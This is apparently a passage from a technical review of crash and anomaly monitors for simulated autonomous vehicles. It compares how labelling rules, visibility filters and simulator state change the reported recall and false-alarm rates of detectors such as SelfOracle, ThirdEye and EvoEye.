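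Scripted anomalies can also be rather arbitrary. AnoVox has one kind of anomalous behavior, sudden braking by the car ahead, and labels that car anomalous while it brakes. The AnoVox paper calls such braking typical of everyday traffic, but it counts as an anomaly because scenarios with hard braking were removed from the training data. CarlAnomaly includes objects that vanish and weather that changes instantly, and recognizing either doesn't help a detector on a real road.

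### Onset marks

Some anomalies have no obvious starting point in the simulator's data. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) includes 15 classes of anomaly, most of them social, such as a child running away from a guardian or a person leaving a bag by the road. The simulator provides the child's exact position and speed, but these don't determine when a running child starts to run away. *SENSE-VAD* marks the onset at the first frame where the anomaly is unambiguous, which for the child is when their path diverges from the guardian's. It labels all frames from the onset to the end of the clip as anomalous and all earlier frames as normal, including the ambiguous ones.

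Nguyen and colleagues chose this rule to avoid inflating recall, but it counts an early alarm as false even if the alarm was right. They set the onset of a pedestrian collision at first contact, so an alarm one second before impact would lower the detector's score, even though a safety monitor is meant to give such warnings. Cheng and colleagues' collision window marks only frames before the impact, so it has the opposite effect.

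Running every label to the end of the clip can also mislabel frames, because the danger may pass before the clip ends. Fu and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, marked the start and end of each risk by hand in about 1,000 CARLA scenarios.

A test can be unfair even when the onset marks are correct. Nguyen and colleagues worried that a model might separate anomalous clips from normal ones by visual cues specific to the simulator. Their dataset has this risk because they used three versions of CARLA and chose the version by anomaly class. For example, the clips of a dog leaving its owner come from a version with a newer graphics engine, so a model could learn to recognize the engine instead of the dog.

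To prevent this, they made matching normal clips that show the same scene without the anomaly, such as a dog that stays on its leash. They also added normal driving from another CARLA dataset and six real-world clips, four of them anomalous. The matched clips are the stronger safeguard because the scene and graphics stay the same. But the release lists only 13 of them for 15 classes, and six real clips are too few to show that a detector works outside the simulator.

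### Ghost boxes and visibility filters

CARLA stores a three-dimensional box for each vehicle. Its sample script converts the box's corners to the camera's coordinates and divides by their distance to find where they fall in the image. This calculation doesn't account for walls in between, so the script also draws ghost boxes, which are outlines around cars behind buildings.

Several obvious filters for removing hidden objects from the labels fail in some cases. Chaar and colleagues describe one that drops any object without lidar points, which can lose distant cars, especially in fog. Another compares the distance to a car's center with the distance in the depth image, so it wrongly deletes a car whose center is behind a pillar but whose hood sticks out. Their own filter checks the class of the pixels in an object's box. CARLA's class map gives all cars the same color, so this filter can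 keep a hidden car when a visible car in front of it fills the hidden car's box.

Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025), in *nuCarla*, avoided that confusion with instance-segmentation cameras, which give each object its own pixel value. They placed one at the same position as each of the car's six ordinary cameras, with the same calibration. A road user kept its label only if its value appeared in at least one of the six segmentation images. They used these images only to make labels, not as input to the detectors.

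The simulator's list can also omit vehicles. Qiao and colleagues found that some parked vehicles in CARLA's ready-made maps are part of the scenery, like the buildings. These vehicles have no separate identity and no accessible ground truth, so when an object detector correctly finds one, the detection counts as a false positive. The researchers had to edit the maps and rebuild CARLA to remove these vehicles.

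Even with perfect object identities, the filter needs a definition of "visible". One pixel of a pedestrian's sleeve may be enough for a filter but not for any real detector. Gazebo, another simulator, can draw a box around either the visible part of an object or the whole object. If a pedestrian walks behind a van in full view of the car, a frame-by-frame filter removes the label as soon as the pedestrian disappears. A competent monitor would still keep track of the pedestrian, so a fairer filter keeps the label for a few seconds after the last sighting.

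### One collision under four labels

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who was behind a parked van until *t* = 8.5 s. The collision happens at *t* = 10 s. The recording has 100 frames, one every 0.1 s from 0.0 to 9.9 s. The monitor raises an alarm on 23 of them: 5 at a harmless shadow (4.0 to 4.4 s), 5 at the parked van (8.0 to 8.4 s) and 13 at the pedestrian (8.7 to 9.9 s).

A 3-second warning window marks frames from 7.0 s onward as hazardous, and a 1-second window marks those from 9.0 s onward. A visibility filter on the 3-second window keeps only the frames from 8.5 s onward. The 15 earlier frames in the window, in which the pedestrian is still hidden, can be labeled safe or excluded from scoring.

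| Label | Hazardous frames | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-second window | 30 | 18 | 5 | 60% | 78% |
| 1-second window | 10 | 10 | 13 | 100% | 43% |
| 3-second window, hidden frames count as safe | 15 | 13 | 10 | 87% | 57% |
| 3-second window, hidden frames left out | 15 | 13 | 5 | 87% | 72% |

The alarms are identical in every row. Shortening the window gives perfect recall but makes the first three alarms at the visible pedestrian count as false. The alarms at the van count as correct in the top row, false in the next two and are ignored in the last. If the onset were defined as first contact, as in SENSE-VAD, all 23 alarms would count as false. A visibility filter would not change the 1-second result, because the pedestrian is in view throughout that second.

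The 1-second window also gives credit for alarms that come too late for braking to prevent the collision. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) counts a collision as avoided only if the system perceives the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking at 7.72 m/s², and it requires at least three consecutive frames of detection. At 30 mph, a car braking at that rate takes about 11.6 meters to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 0.87 seconds. Braking therefore has to begin by about 9.13 s. The monitor's alarm at 8.7 s, on the third frame with the pedestrian in view, is early enough. But eight of the ten hazardous frames in the 1-second window come after the braking deadline, so a monitor that first raised an alarm at 9.2 s would still get 80% recall.

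### Whether hidden hazards should count

One reason to keep hidden hazards in the labels is that the car can hit people it cannot see. Another is that filtering out hazards the sensors cannot detect rewards poor sensors. If an engineer removes the lidar, hazards that only the lidar could detect drop out of the test, and measured recall may rise while the car becomes less safe.

The case for removing positive frames from before the pedestrian is visible is that no onboard detector can distinguish identical observations, so misses on those frames are weak evidence of its quality. On the unfiltered 3-second label, a monitor that responded to the pedestrian from the first visible frame would get only 50% recall. With the filter it would get 100%, which better measures how well it used the observations it had.

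Some experimental evidence supports filtering as a way to prepare training data. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network to imitate an expert program that reads simulator state. They stopped the expert from reacting to road users outside the network's camera view and made it rely less on exact speeds. With the same network and amount of data, the average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. They changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the visibility restriction.

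The result also doesn't carry over easily to monitors. When an expert brakes for a pedestrian the network can't see, nothing in the network's input explains the action. But a monitor trained to predict the probability of danger can learn from such events how often a parked van conceals someone. If a filter marked all those cases safe, the monitor would learn that parked vans are harmless.

Slowing down at a blind corner can be right even when nobody is there. In *Pictura* (2026), a camera-only driving agent slowed at blind corners whether or not a vehicle was hidden around them, while an agent with privileged state accelerated when the road was empty. Under unfiltered labels, a monitor that raised an alarm at each of those corners would be correct only when a vehicle was hidden there. If frames with a hidden vehicle were labeled safe, every alarm would count as false. Excluding those frames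 from scoring would remove the penalty when a vehicle is there, but alarms at empty corners would still count as false.

Fu and Chen avoid part of the problem by keeping occlusion as a risk category and giving their model "phantom boxes" over the hidden regions. The model can then flag where someone might emerge.

A test report should give results for both filtered and unfiltered labels, along with the warning window and the exact definition of "visible". Unfiltered recall measures how much of the danger the monitor caught, and filtered recall measures how much it caught of what it could have seen. A large difference between them suggests that better sensors or slower driving near blind spots would help, while low filtered recall suggests a problem with the detector itself. For the collision above, the report would give a recall of 60% without the filter and 87% with it, and note that the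 pedestrian was hidden for half of the three-second window.

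## Sensor-only detectors scored in simulation

Researchers first tested perception-only detectors on small networks that steer a simulated car around a track, usually in rain, snow or fog. More recently, they have tested detectors on complete driving systems in traffic. One type of detector did very well in bad weather but was little better than chance at predicting highway collisions, because of what its score measures.

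### Reconstruction error

SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind, watches networks that steer using images from a single camera. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) drove ten laps of each of three tracks by hand in the Udacity simulator, in normal conditions, and used the images to train SelfOracle's autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The compressed code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as the usual look of road and sky. Snow disrupts those regularities, so the rebuilt image differs more from the original.

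For an image *x* with width *W*, height *H* and *C* color channels, and its rebuilt version *x*′, the anomaly score is the mean squared difference over all pixels and channels:

*e* = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)².

SelfOracle averages the most recent scores so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

Stocco and Calzana set the threshold using only normal images, because the detector is meant for situations nobody has recorded yet. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on those images and put the threshold where a chosen share ε of the curve lies above it. In their worked example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, giving a mean error of 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 1% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.065.

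The tests ran the monitor with three driving networks, including Nvidia's DAVE-2. Each network drove each track once in normal conditions and seven times with a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. The intensity of these conditions rose and fell every 60 seconds. The game engine recorded each time the car touched anything other than the road, and those events became the labels. An alarm counted as correct only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash or road departure, which would have left a fallback those last four seconds to act.

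With ε set to 5%, the autoencoder with the highest recall caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions, close to the intended rate, and in 11.9% of failure-free windows in the altered conditions. With ε at 1%, recall fell to 56% and the two false-alarm rates fell to 0.2% and 5.2%. The baseline, DeepRoad, compares features of each image with those of a sample of training images. At the 5% setting, it caught 33% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in the altered conditions.

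SelfOracle clearly beat DeepRoad, but it raised 1,027 false alarms and only 405 correct ones in those conditions. Its performance barely dropped when Stocco and Calzana moved the window back to six seconds before the failure. They had expected a larger drop, and suggested that the tracks contained so much injected weather that the detector could respond to it almost anywhere. If so, SelfOracle was partly detecting conditions in which crashes were common, which is easier than detecting an approaching crash.

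### Faults inside the driving network

A camera image on a sunny day looks the same to SelfOracle whether the network doing the steering is good or bad. ThirdEye, a later monitor by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, looks at how the driving network uses the image. It computes an attention map, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the steering angle. If *f* is the driving network, the map is the derivative

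*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*.

These derivatives fluctuate a lot from pixel to pixel, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. In normal driving, the bright areas of the map tend to follow the edges of the road. Shortly before a failure, much of the attention may shift to the background.

ThirdEye can score the map by its average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. It then takes the mean or the highest score in a short window and sets the threshold as SelfOracle does, for an expected false-positive rate of 5%.

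The test used DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator and included 349 failures. About a third happened in bad weather or changing light. The rest happened in sunshine, with deliberately damaged copies of DAVE-2, some trained on wrong steering labels. Stocco and colleagues checked for an alarm in one-second windows one, two and three seconds before each failure.

On the damaged networks, ThirdEye, scoring the change between maps, caught all or nearly all failures at each distance, with a precision of about 69%. SelfOracle, also using the highest score in each window, averaged 74% recall and 48% precision. In one case, a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds beforehand, but SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road and the view had become unfamiliar. In mild bad weather, ThirdEye's recall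 was 96% and SelfOracle's was 98%.

The false-alarm results are less clear. The researchers report no measured false-positive rate, and their descriptions conflict on whether they counted false alarms in normal or abnormal driving. Under either description, this version's precision averaged 44% over all the tests, so more than half of its alarms were false.

MarMot, a monitor by Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, also draws on the driving network's behavior, but needs only its output. It changes the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then runs the network again. If the image is mirrored, for example, the steering angle should change sign, and the score is the size of the discrepancy:

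*u* = |−*f*(*x*) − *f*(mirrored *x*)|.

A network that steers 5° right on the original image and 4° left on the mirror image scores 1°. If it steers 5° right on both, it scores 10°. MarMot's other four changes (darkening, higher contrast, noise and blur) should leave the steering almost unchanged.

The check takes little compute, since each change requires only one extra run of the network. But a consistent network can still be wrong. If it fails to turn at a bend, it may fail in the same way on the mirror image, and the score then stays at zero.

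Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest score in a set of normal drives. They reused simulator recordings from the ThirdEye study and counted an alarm as correct if it came at any time in the stretch of on-road driving before a failure. In bad weather, the best of the five checks, the mirror check, caught 54% of 65 road departures, while SelfOracle caught all of them. When damaged networks drove the car, the contrast check caught 88% of 180 departures and SelfOracle caught 79%.

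Both of those checks had a false-positive rate of 20%, compared with 17% for SelfOracle. These rates are almost useless for comparison because they are based on only ten normal cases, so a single false alarm changes the rate by ten percentage points. The normal cases also came from a recording used to train both the driving network and the autoencoder, which probably made false alarms less likely.

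### Disagreement between sensors

DAVE-2 has one camera and one output, so a monitor can compare it only with itself. A modular system such as Apollo has several sensors that should detect the same obstacles. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compared four lists of obstacles from Apollo: one each from the camera, lidar and radar, and the combined list from the sensor-fusion module.

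The researchers ran three checks on each of the six possible pairs of lists, using only the area that both sources cover. A check fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles, if two matching obstacles are at least 2.5 meters apart, or if the lists assign the same obstacle to different classes. A failed check means that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but doesn't identify which, so the researchers trained a probabilistic model to infer the most likely faults from all 18 results together. For example, if the camera's list conflicts with both the lidar's and the radar's, and those two match, the camera is probably at fault.

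The tests ran the monitor on Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, in ten scenarios that included an overturned truck, a cyclist crossing an intersection and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The time of day and the weather varied. Every 0.3 seconds, the labeling script applied the same three checks to each sensor's obstacle list and the simulator's own. The label therefore marks a current perception error, so it needs no warning window, and an error counts whether or not it endangers anyone.

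Raising an alarm after any failed check correctly indicated whether anything was wrong in 89% of the 165 test cases, and none of the more elaborate methods did better in that comparison. The probabilistic model was better at locating the fault, with 93% accuracy. Antonante and colleagues report precision above 90% and recall above 80% for most fault-detection methods, but they do not give a false-positive rate.

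In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so a check failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 meters per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds of hard braking to stop. Then the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists of detected objects agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view.

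Cross-checks cannot detect a mistake that all the available sensors share. They also miss pedestrians hidden from every sensor, like those in the parked-van example, because the sensors don't disagree. They can help when the system overlooks a pedestrian in plain view.

### Prediction error

A world model is a network that uses a vehicle's recent observations and actions to generate what the vehicle should observe, often a moment into the future. The difference between the generated and actual observations can serve as an anomaly score. A model that predicts over time can respond to strange movement as well as strange appearance, unlike an autoencoder that rebuilds one image at a time. For example, if the car ahead brakes for no visible reason, every object in the image may be familiar, but the next frame will still differ from the prediction.

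*UMAD* (2024) applies this idea with a world model called MUVO. It measures the "perceptual difference" between the two images by passing both through an image-recognition network and comparing the extracted features, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalize a slight blur or shift. It combines the result with image segmentation, which divides the picture into regions, so that it can mark a whole strange object instead of scattered pixels.

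The test used AnoVox, the CARLA dataset with an ape and household furniture on the road. *UMAD* reports a 36.90% reduction in FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, but the reduction alone doesn't show how many false alarms remain. The quality of MUVO's images varied widely in some circumstances, which affected detection. This is a basic weakness of the approach, since a badly generated image can raise the anomaly score when the road is normal.

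AnoVox's labels mark strange objects, so the result doesn't show whether the detector can predict crashes. Prediction error may even be low before some crashes. For example, a car that drifts steadily toward a parked truck is easy to predict until impact.

### Predicting collisions in traffic

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with EvoEye comes closest to the conditions a deployed monitor would face. It ran Apollo in CARLA with its full perception software and compared four monitors on the same drives. On the highway, six vehicles followed, overtook, cut in and braked suddenly, with 20 adjustable settings for their positions, speeds and timing. At the intersection, five vehicles turned or crossed in front of the car, with 10 settings. The researchers sampled the settings at random instead of injecting bad weather.

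EvoEye's monitor learns directly from collisions. Separate networks encode the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the vehicle's planned path and its control commands. The number of obstacles changes from frame to frame, so the first two networks use learned weights to combine lists of any length into summaries of fixed size. Further layers merge the four summaries for each frame, then combine five consecutive frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The network has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

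The learned baseline was an autoencoder modeled on SelfOracle, but it reconstructed Apollo's messages instead of camera images. Two other baselines used rules. One was time to collision, and the other was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which raises an alarm when the gap is smaller than the distance needed under assumed reaction times and braking. Cheng and colleagues chose two thresholds for each monitor, aiming for false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

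The table gives each monitor's recall on single frames, with its actual false-positive rate on the test drives in parentheses. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, which is impossible where recall is zero.

| Monitor | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye's monitor | 48.9% (7.0%) | 25.0% (1.9%) | 64.8% (4.8%) | 25.2% (0.7%) |
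| Autoencoder | 11.1% (7.3%) | 1.5% (1.7%) | 23.4% (8.7%) | 7.2% (3.2%) |
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% (6.0%) | 8.9% (1.4%) |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0% | 0% | 2.0% (0.5%) | 2.0% (0.5%) |

An alarm that went off at random would have a recall equal to its false-positive rate. On the highway, the autoencoder did only slightly better than that at the looser threshold and no better at the stricter one, probably because these collisions develop from ordinary traffic. Two seconds before a cut-in crash, Apollo's messages may look much like those from the many cut-ins that end safely, so measuring unfamiliarity would do little to distinguish them.

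The number of modules EvoEye's monitor reads, four, explains little of its lead. A version that read only perception messages still had an AUROC of 0.719 on the highway and 0.905 at the intersection, while the autoencoder, which read all four modules, had 0.579 and 0.714. Training on collisions probably matters more, although the two networks also differ in design.

### The rule-based baselines

Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether the two rules used Apollo's detections or the simulator's exact positions and speeds. If the rules used Apollo's detections, all four monitors worked from onboard data, and some of the rules' misses may have come from Apollo's perception errors. If they used the simulator's values, they were oracle monitors, and EvoEye's monitor outperformed them with less information.

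The highway result for time to collision is strange. The rule raised no alarm on any frame of the 25 drives that ended in a collision, even though the gap between two vehicles must close before they collide. The rule may have considered only the vehicle ahead in the same lane and ignored one moving in from the side. Low values may also have been so common in safe highway traffic that the researchers had to set a very strict threshold, or Apollo may have lost track of the other car. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they provide little evidence of how well a carefully built rule would do.

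At the intersection, time to collision responded to every crash, but its median warning was only 1.1 seconds. At the 5% target, it also raised an alarm in all 33 drives without a collision.

### Whole drives

EvoEye's monitor looks much better when scored by drive instead of by frame. At the 5% target, it raised an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 such drives at the intersection. However, the published precision implies that it also raised false alarms in 42 of the 50 safe highway drives and 26 of the 33 safe intersection drives. The highway drives averaged about 22 seconds, or more than 400 frames, so even a modest false-positive rate per frame is enough to set off an alarm in most of them. The autoencoder raised an alarm in 24 of the 25 highway collision drives and in all 50 safe ones.

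The stricter threshold helped at the intersection, where EvoEye's monitor caught 64 of 99 collisions and raised an alarm in only 4 of 33 safe drives. On the highway, it caught 21 of 25 collisions but still raised an alarm in 30 of 50 safe drives. Requiring three alarm frames in a row reduced the number of safe drives with alarms to 19, but also reduced the number of collisions caught to 16.

The warning times need the same caution. At the 5% target, EvoEye's median warning on the highway was 4.2 seconds, but the label covers only the last three seconds before a collision, so at least half of the first alarms fell on frames labeled safe. Some of these alarms may have been responses to real early signs of danger, but others were probably coincidences, given how often the monitor raised an alarm in drives where nothing happened. At the intersection, the median was 2.8 seconds, just inside the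 three-second window.

### Learning from missed collisions

After the first round of training, EvoEye searches for new simulated scenarios similar to those on which the monitor's predictions were worst, runs them and retrains the monitor on the results. After six more hours of simulation, and with thresholds set to target 5% false positives, the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe highway frames it had originally missed and 48% of those at the intersection. When the six extra hours used randomly chosen scenarios instead, it caught 14% and 39%.

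For those frames, the onboard messages contained a usable sign of the coming crash that the original monitor had failed to learn. It is unknown how many of the remaining misses occurred because the messages lacked the necessary information. The same search barely improved the autoencoder, and its highway AUROC did not rise. The autoencoder learns what collision-free driving looks like, so it can't use examples of crashes to learn which ordinary-looking moments are dangerous.

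### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

The recall measured for SelfOracle's design can depend heavily on the test. Three studies tested its best-known autoencoder on failures of the same driving network, DAVE-2, in the same simulator and in bad weather or changing light. Recall ranged from 71% to 100%, even though Stocco and colleagues took their severe-weather recordings from SelfOracle's published data.

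| Study and conditions | When an alarm counts as correct | Recall | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana, severe | In a 3-second window ending over 4 seconds before failure | 76% | 4.2% of normal windows, 13.4% of others |
| Stocco and colleagues, severe, mean score | In a 1-second window, 1 to 3 seconds before failure | 71% | Precision 17% |
| Stocco and colleagues, severe, highest score | Same | 87% | Precision 23% |
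| Stocco and colleagues, mild, highest score | Same | 98% | Precision 23% |
| Ayerdi and colleagues, mostly mild | At any time on the road before failure | 100% | 17% of ten normal cases |

Changing from the mean score to the highest score in each window added 16 percentage points. Allowing an alarm at any time before the failure made a perfect score possible. The threshold rules also differ, since the first two studies used a fitted curve and the third added a 10% margin to the highest normal score. The false-alarm figures measure different quantities, so they can't be used to adjust the recall figures to a common standard.

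Comparisons between systems are harder still. EvoEye's 48.9% recall on highway frames is not directly comparable with ThirdEye's 99% average over all its tests, because ThirdEye had to flag a second of driving before a steering network left an otherwise familiar track, while EvoEye had to flag individual frames before crashes with moving traffic. Antonante and colleagues counted perception errors, and *UMAD* counted parts of an image. Ranking systems requires the same drives, label and measured false-positive rate, so the results within Cheng and colleagues' table are more informative than any comparison across papers. Even there, the autoencoder's measured false-positive rate at the intersection was 8.7%, compared with 4.8% for EvoEye, so the thresholds gave the weaker monitor an advantage in recall.

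### What fog and rain leave untested

SelfOracle's perfect recall in Ayerdi and colleagues' simulator test is weak evidence that it can recognize an approaching road departure. Fog, rain or snow was present from the start of each bad-weather recording, and the test counted false alarms only in normal conditions. A monitor that detected only bad weather and had no information about the road would raise an alarm before every failure in bad weather and never in sunshine, so it would have 100% recall on those failures and a false-positive rate of zero.

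The missing cases are foggy drives in which the car stays on the road. When Stocco and Calzana included such stretches, their false-positive rate more than doubled. Ayerdi and colleagues tested harmless anomalies only on a small physical rover. On one circuit, the mirror check raised no false alarms in 30 normal laps, but it raised false alarms in 13 of 26 laps with mild image distortions that the rover handled without trouble.

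Recognizing fog is useful because a network trained only in sunshine shouldn't be driving in it, though a simple visibility sensor might check operating conditions just as well. Detecting fog doesn't show whether the monitor would respond to a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing on a clear afternoon, or to a car cutting in on a dry highway. The networks in the fog and rain tests only had to follow a track, so most of the hazards of ordinary traffic never arose.

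None of these experiments let an alarm change how the car drove. The researchers scored the alarms against failures that happened anyway. The four seconds that SelfOracle left for a fallback and the 1.4-second stop in the deer scenario are estimates of what braking could have achieved.

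## Experiments that give or withhold simulator state

After six extra hours of targeted simulation, EvoEye's monitor still missed more than two-thirds of the unsafe highway frames it had missed at first. Giving the software exact simulator state and measuring how much it improves could show how many of those misses came from a lack of information. Researchers have done this for path prediction, cruise control and the replay of simulated crashes. Other experiments use simulator state only in training and test the software without it.

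### Exact state in path prediction

In the largest of these comparisons, *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained networks to predict a simulated car's path as six future points, using more than 12,000 recorded routes. The camera-based networks received images from four sides of the car, the car's own motion and a route command. The main measure was final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the sixth point.

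| Model | What it reads about road users at test time | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain camera model | Camera images | 1.815 m |
| Matched control | Camera images | 1.716 m |
| Camera model with simulator labels in training | Camera images | 1.223 m |
| Model given a selected few road users | Simulator data on those few | 1.146 m |
| Model given all road users | Exact simulator state | 0.174 m |

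The simulator labels described where each nearby road user was, how relevant it was to the car's path and where it went next. During training, the network learned to predict these along with the path. At test time it used only the cameras, the car's motion and the command, so a real car could run it.

This network also has extra layers for representing individual road users, which could have improved the result without labels. The matched control has the same layers and training procedure but no labels, so it is a fairer baseline than the plain model. The labels reduced error by 28.7% relative to the matched control, and error fell on 1,417 of 1,494 test routes.

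Khanzada and Kwon also trained the network to copy the predictions of a model that takes simulator state as input. Without the road-user labels, this left the error at 1.716 m. When they shuffled those predictions so that they belonged to the wrong scenes, the error was 1.772 m. Privileged information therefore helped when the network was trained on labels of what was in the scene, but not when it was trained only on better path predictions.

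The gap between the matched control and exact state is 1.54 m, and the labels closed about a third of it. The cameras must have captured the information behind that improvement, because the control received the same images but failed to use it. The remaining 1.05 m could come from road users the cameras couldn't see, road users they captured poorly, or a network that had not learned all it could. Khanzada and Kwon could not separate these causes because their test data had no verified record of which road users were visible.

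The 0.174 m figure also calls for some caution. A model with simulator data on only the few most relevant road users did barely better than the best camera model, and the paper doesn't explain why the full list was so much more useful. The full list may have helped so much because the recorded driver used it too. Programs that read simulator state do most of the expert driving in CARLA data sets, and such a program is easier to predict when the model has the same inputs.

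These results measure path prediction, not anomaly detection. The test was open loop, so a bad prediction never changed the drive, and the error was averaged over 467,728 moments of mostly ordinary driving. In the seconds before a crash, exact state might reduce the error by much more or much less than a meter. A network can also predict a path to within 20 centimeters without estimating whether the path is dangerous.

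### Perfect perception in a moving car

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports closed-loop tests in CARLA of a car that keeps to its lane and follows another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, six weather settings and three steering controllers. The controller needs the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane's center and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

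The car finished all 54 scenarios safely when the simulator supplied these numbers, but only the nine in clear weather when two neural networks estimated them from camera images. Using the networks' estimates, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog.

The comparison isolates perception unusually well because nothing ever blocks the view of the vehicle ahead. But the weather settings were deliberately extreme, and the perception networks, YOLOv8n and LaneNet, are small or old by 2026 standards. The perception system also used CARLA's depth camera, which gives exact distances, so even the "learned" version had some privileged information. A car that had to estimate distance from ordinary images might have done worse.

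Miao and colleagues then added a correction that needs no simulator state at run time. They collected about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states and used them to train a network that takes a perceived state and predicts a set of true states that could have produced it. While the car is driving, the correction gives the controller the riskiest state in that set. If the car perceives a 20-meter gap but such readings have sometimes come from a 14-meter gap, the controller acts as though the gap were 14 meters.

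With this correction, the car finished 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safely, and took only 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect perception. The car could therefore avoid much of the damage from bad perception without better perception, by allowing for how wrong its estimates tended to be.

Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The benefit of better state information also depended on the steering controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction prevented failure in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. The third controller may have taken the car into states that were rare in the network's training data, or it may have had less room for error.

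### Replaying crashes with the truth

A monitor's developer would like to know which crashes better perception could have prevented. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for simulated crashes in which only one module of the driving system had made an error. They ran Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA and checked for errors in the last half-second before impact. They then reran each crash with the faulty module's output replaced.

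Replacing the perception output with the simulator's own list of bounding boxes prevented 49.3 of 55.3 crashes, or 89% (counts are averages over three runs of the search). Replacing the predictions with the path each vehicle had actually taken in the original run prevented 67.3 of 75.3. Replacing planning and control with immediate braking prevented every crash, but this tests emergency braking rather than correct planning.

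The 89% applies only to crashes that the researchers selected because perception alone had gone wrong. Such crashes were uncommon in their preliminary study, which ran two existing crash-finding tools. Perception was the only faulty module in 9 of the 98 crashes found by the first tool and 6 of the 265 found by the second. No single module explained 47 of the first tool's crashes and 190 of the second's, typically because several modules had erred.

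The timing is also odd, because the true boxes replaced the perceived ones no more than half a second before the original impact. In that time, hard braking at 7.72 m/s², the rate in the *CarlaNCAP* test, shortens the distance a car covers by only about one meter. The prevented crashes must therefore have been ones that a small change could avoid, or the reruns must have differed in some other way. Avoiding a pedestrian who steps out directly in front of the car would require an earlier correction.

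Wang and colleagues also damaged perception on purpose by randomly shifting or resizing the perceived boxes in 100 uneventful drives. Changes of up to 10% caused a failure in about 3% of drives, and changes of up to 50% caused a failure in about 19%. A monitor that perfectly detected these perception errors would have raised an alarm in many drives that ended safely. To predict crashes, the monitor also has to estimate whether an error matters to the car's plan.

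### Seeing the future instead of the whole scene

A monitor can lack information about events because they haven't happened yet, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *SafeDriveVLA*. Their driving system includes a world model, which predicts how the camera view will change over the next 2.5 seconds. It predicts features, the lists of numbers an image network computes from a picture, rather than the picture itself.

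To test whether these features carry information about danger, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to recognize frames that CARLA's expert driver had flagged as hazardous. They then tested it on 5,095 short clips that began without a hazard. For each later moment in a clip, the probe received either features from the first frame, features predicted by the world model, or features from the actual camera frame at that moment.

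| Seconds after the start | First frame | Predicted features | True later frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Xie and colleagues calculated that the predicted features recovered between 49% and 78% of the benefit of having the true later frame. This gain may not come from prediction alone, because the world model received the actions that the expert actually took during the clip. An expert that has flagged a hazard is likely to brake, so the actions may reveal the hazard before the camera does. A monitor on the road can read its vehicle's planned actions, but not the ones it will actually take.

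Xie and colleagues call the true later features an "oracle", but these features come from a camera, not from simulator state. At two seconds, waiting for the real frame raises the probe's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79, its highest score with the real frame. The expert uses the simulator's exact positions and speeds to decide when to brake, so a monitor that read the same state and applied the same rule would presumably reproduce the expert's flags almost perfectly. Some of the remaining 0.21 must therefore be due to limits in what the camera saw, what the image network kept or what the small probe could learn. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

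### Learning with privileged information

Simulator state can still be useful in training when it is unavailable at test time. In learning with privileged information, each training example contains the onboard observations *o*, the simulator state *s* and the correct answer, but the finished model receives only *o*. The extra road-user labels in Khanzada and Kwon's experiment are one example. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) trained a camera-based driving network partly with privileged simulator signals and then tested it in a full-size Lexus.

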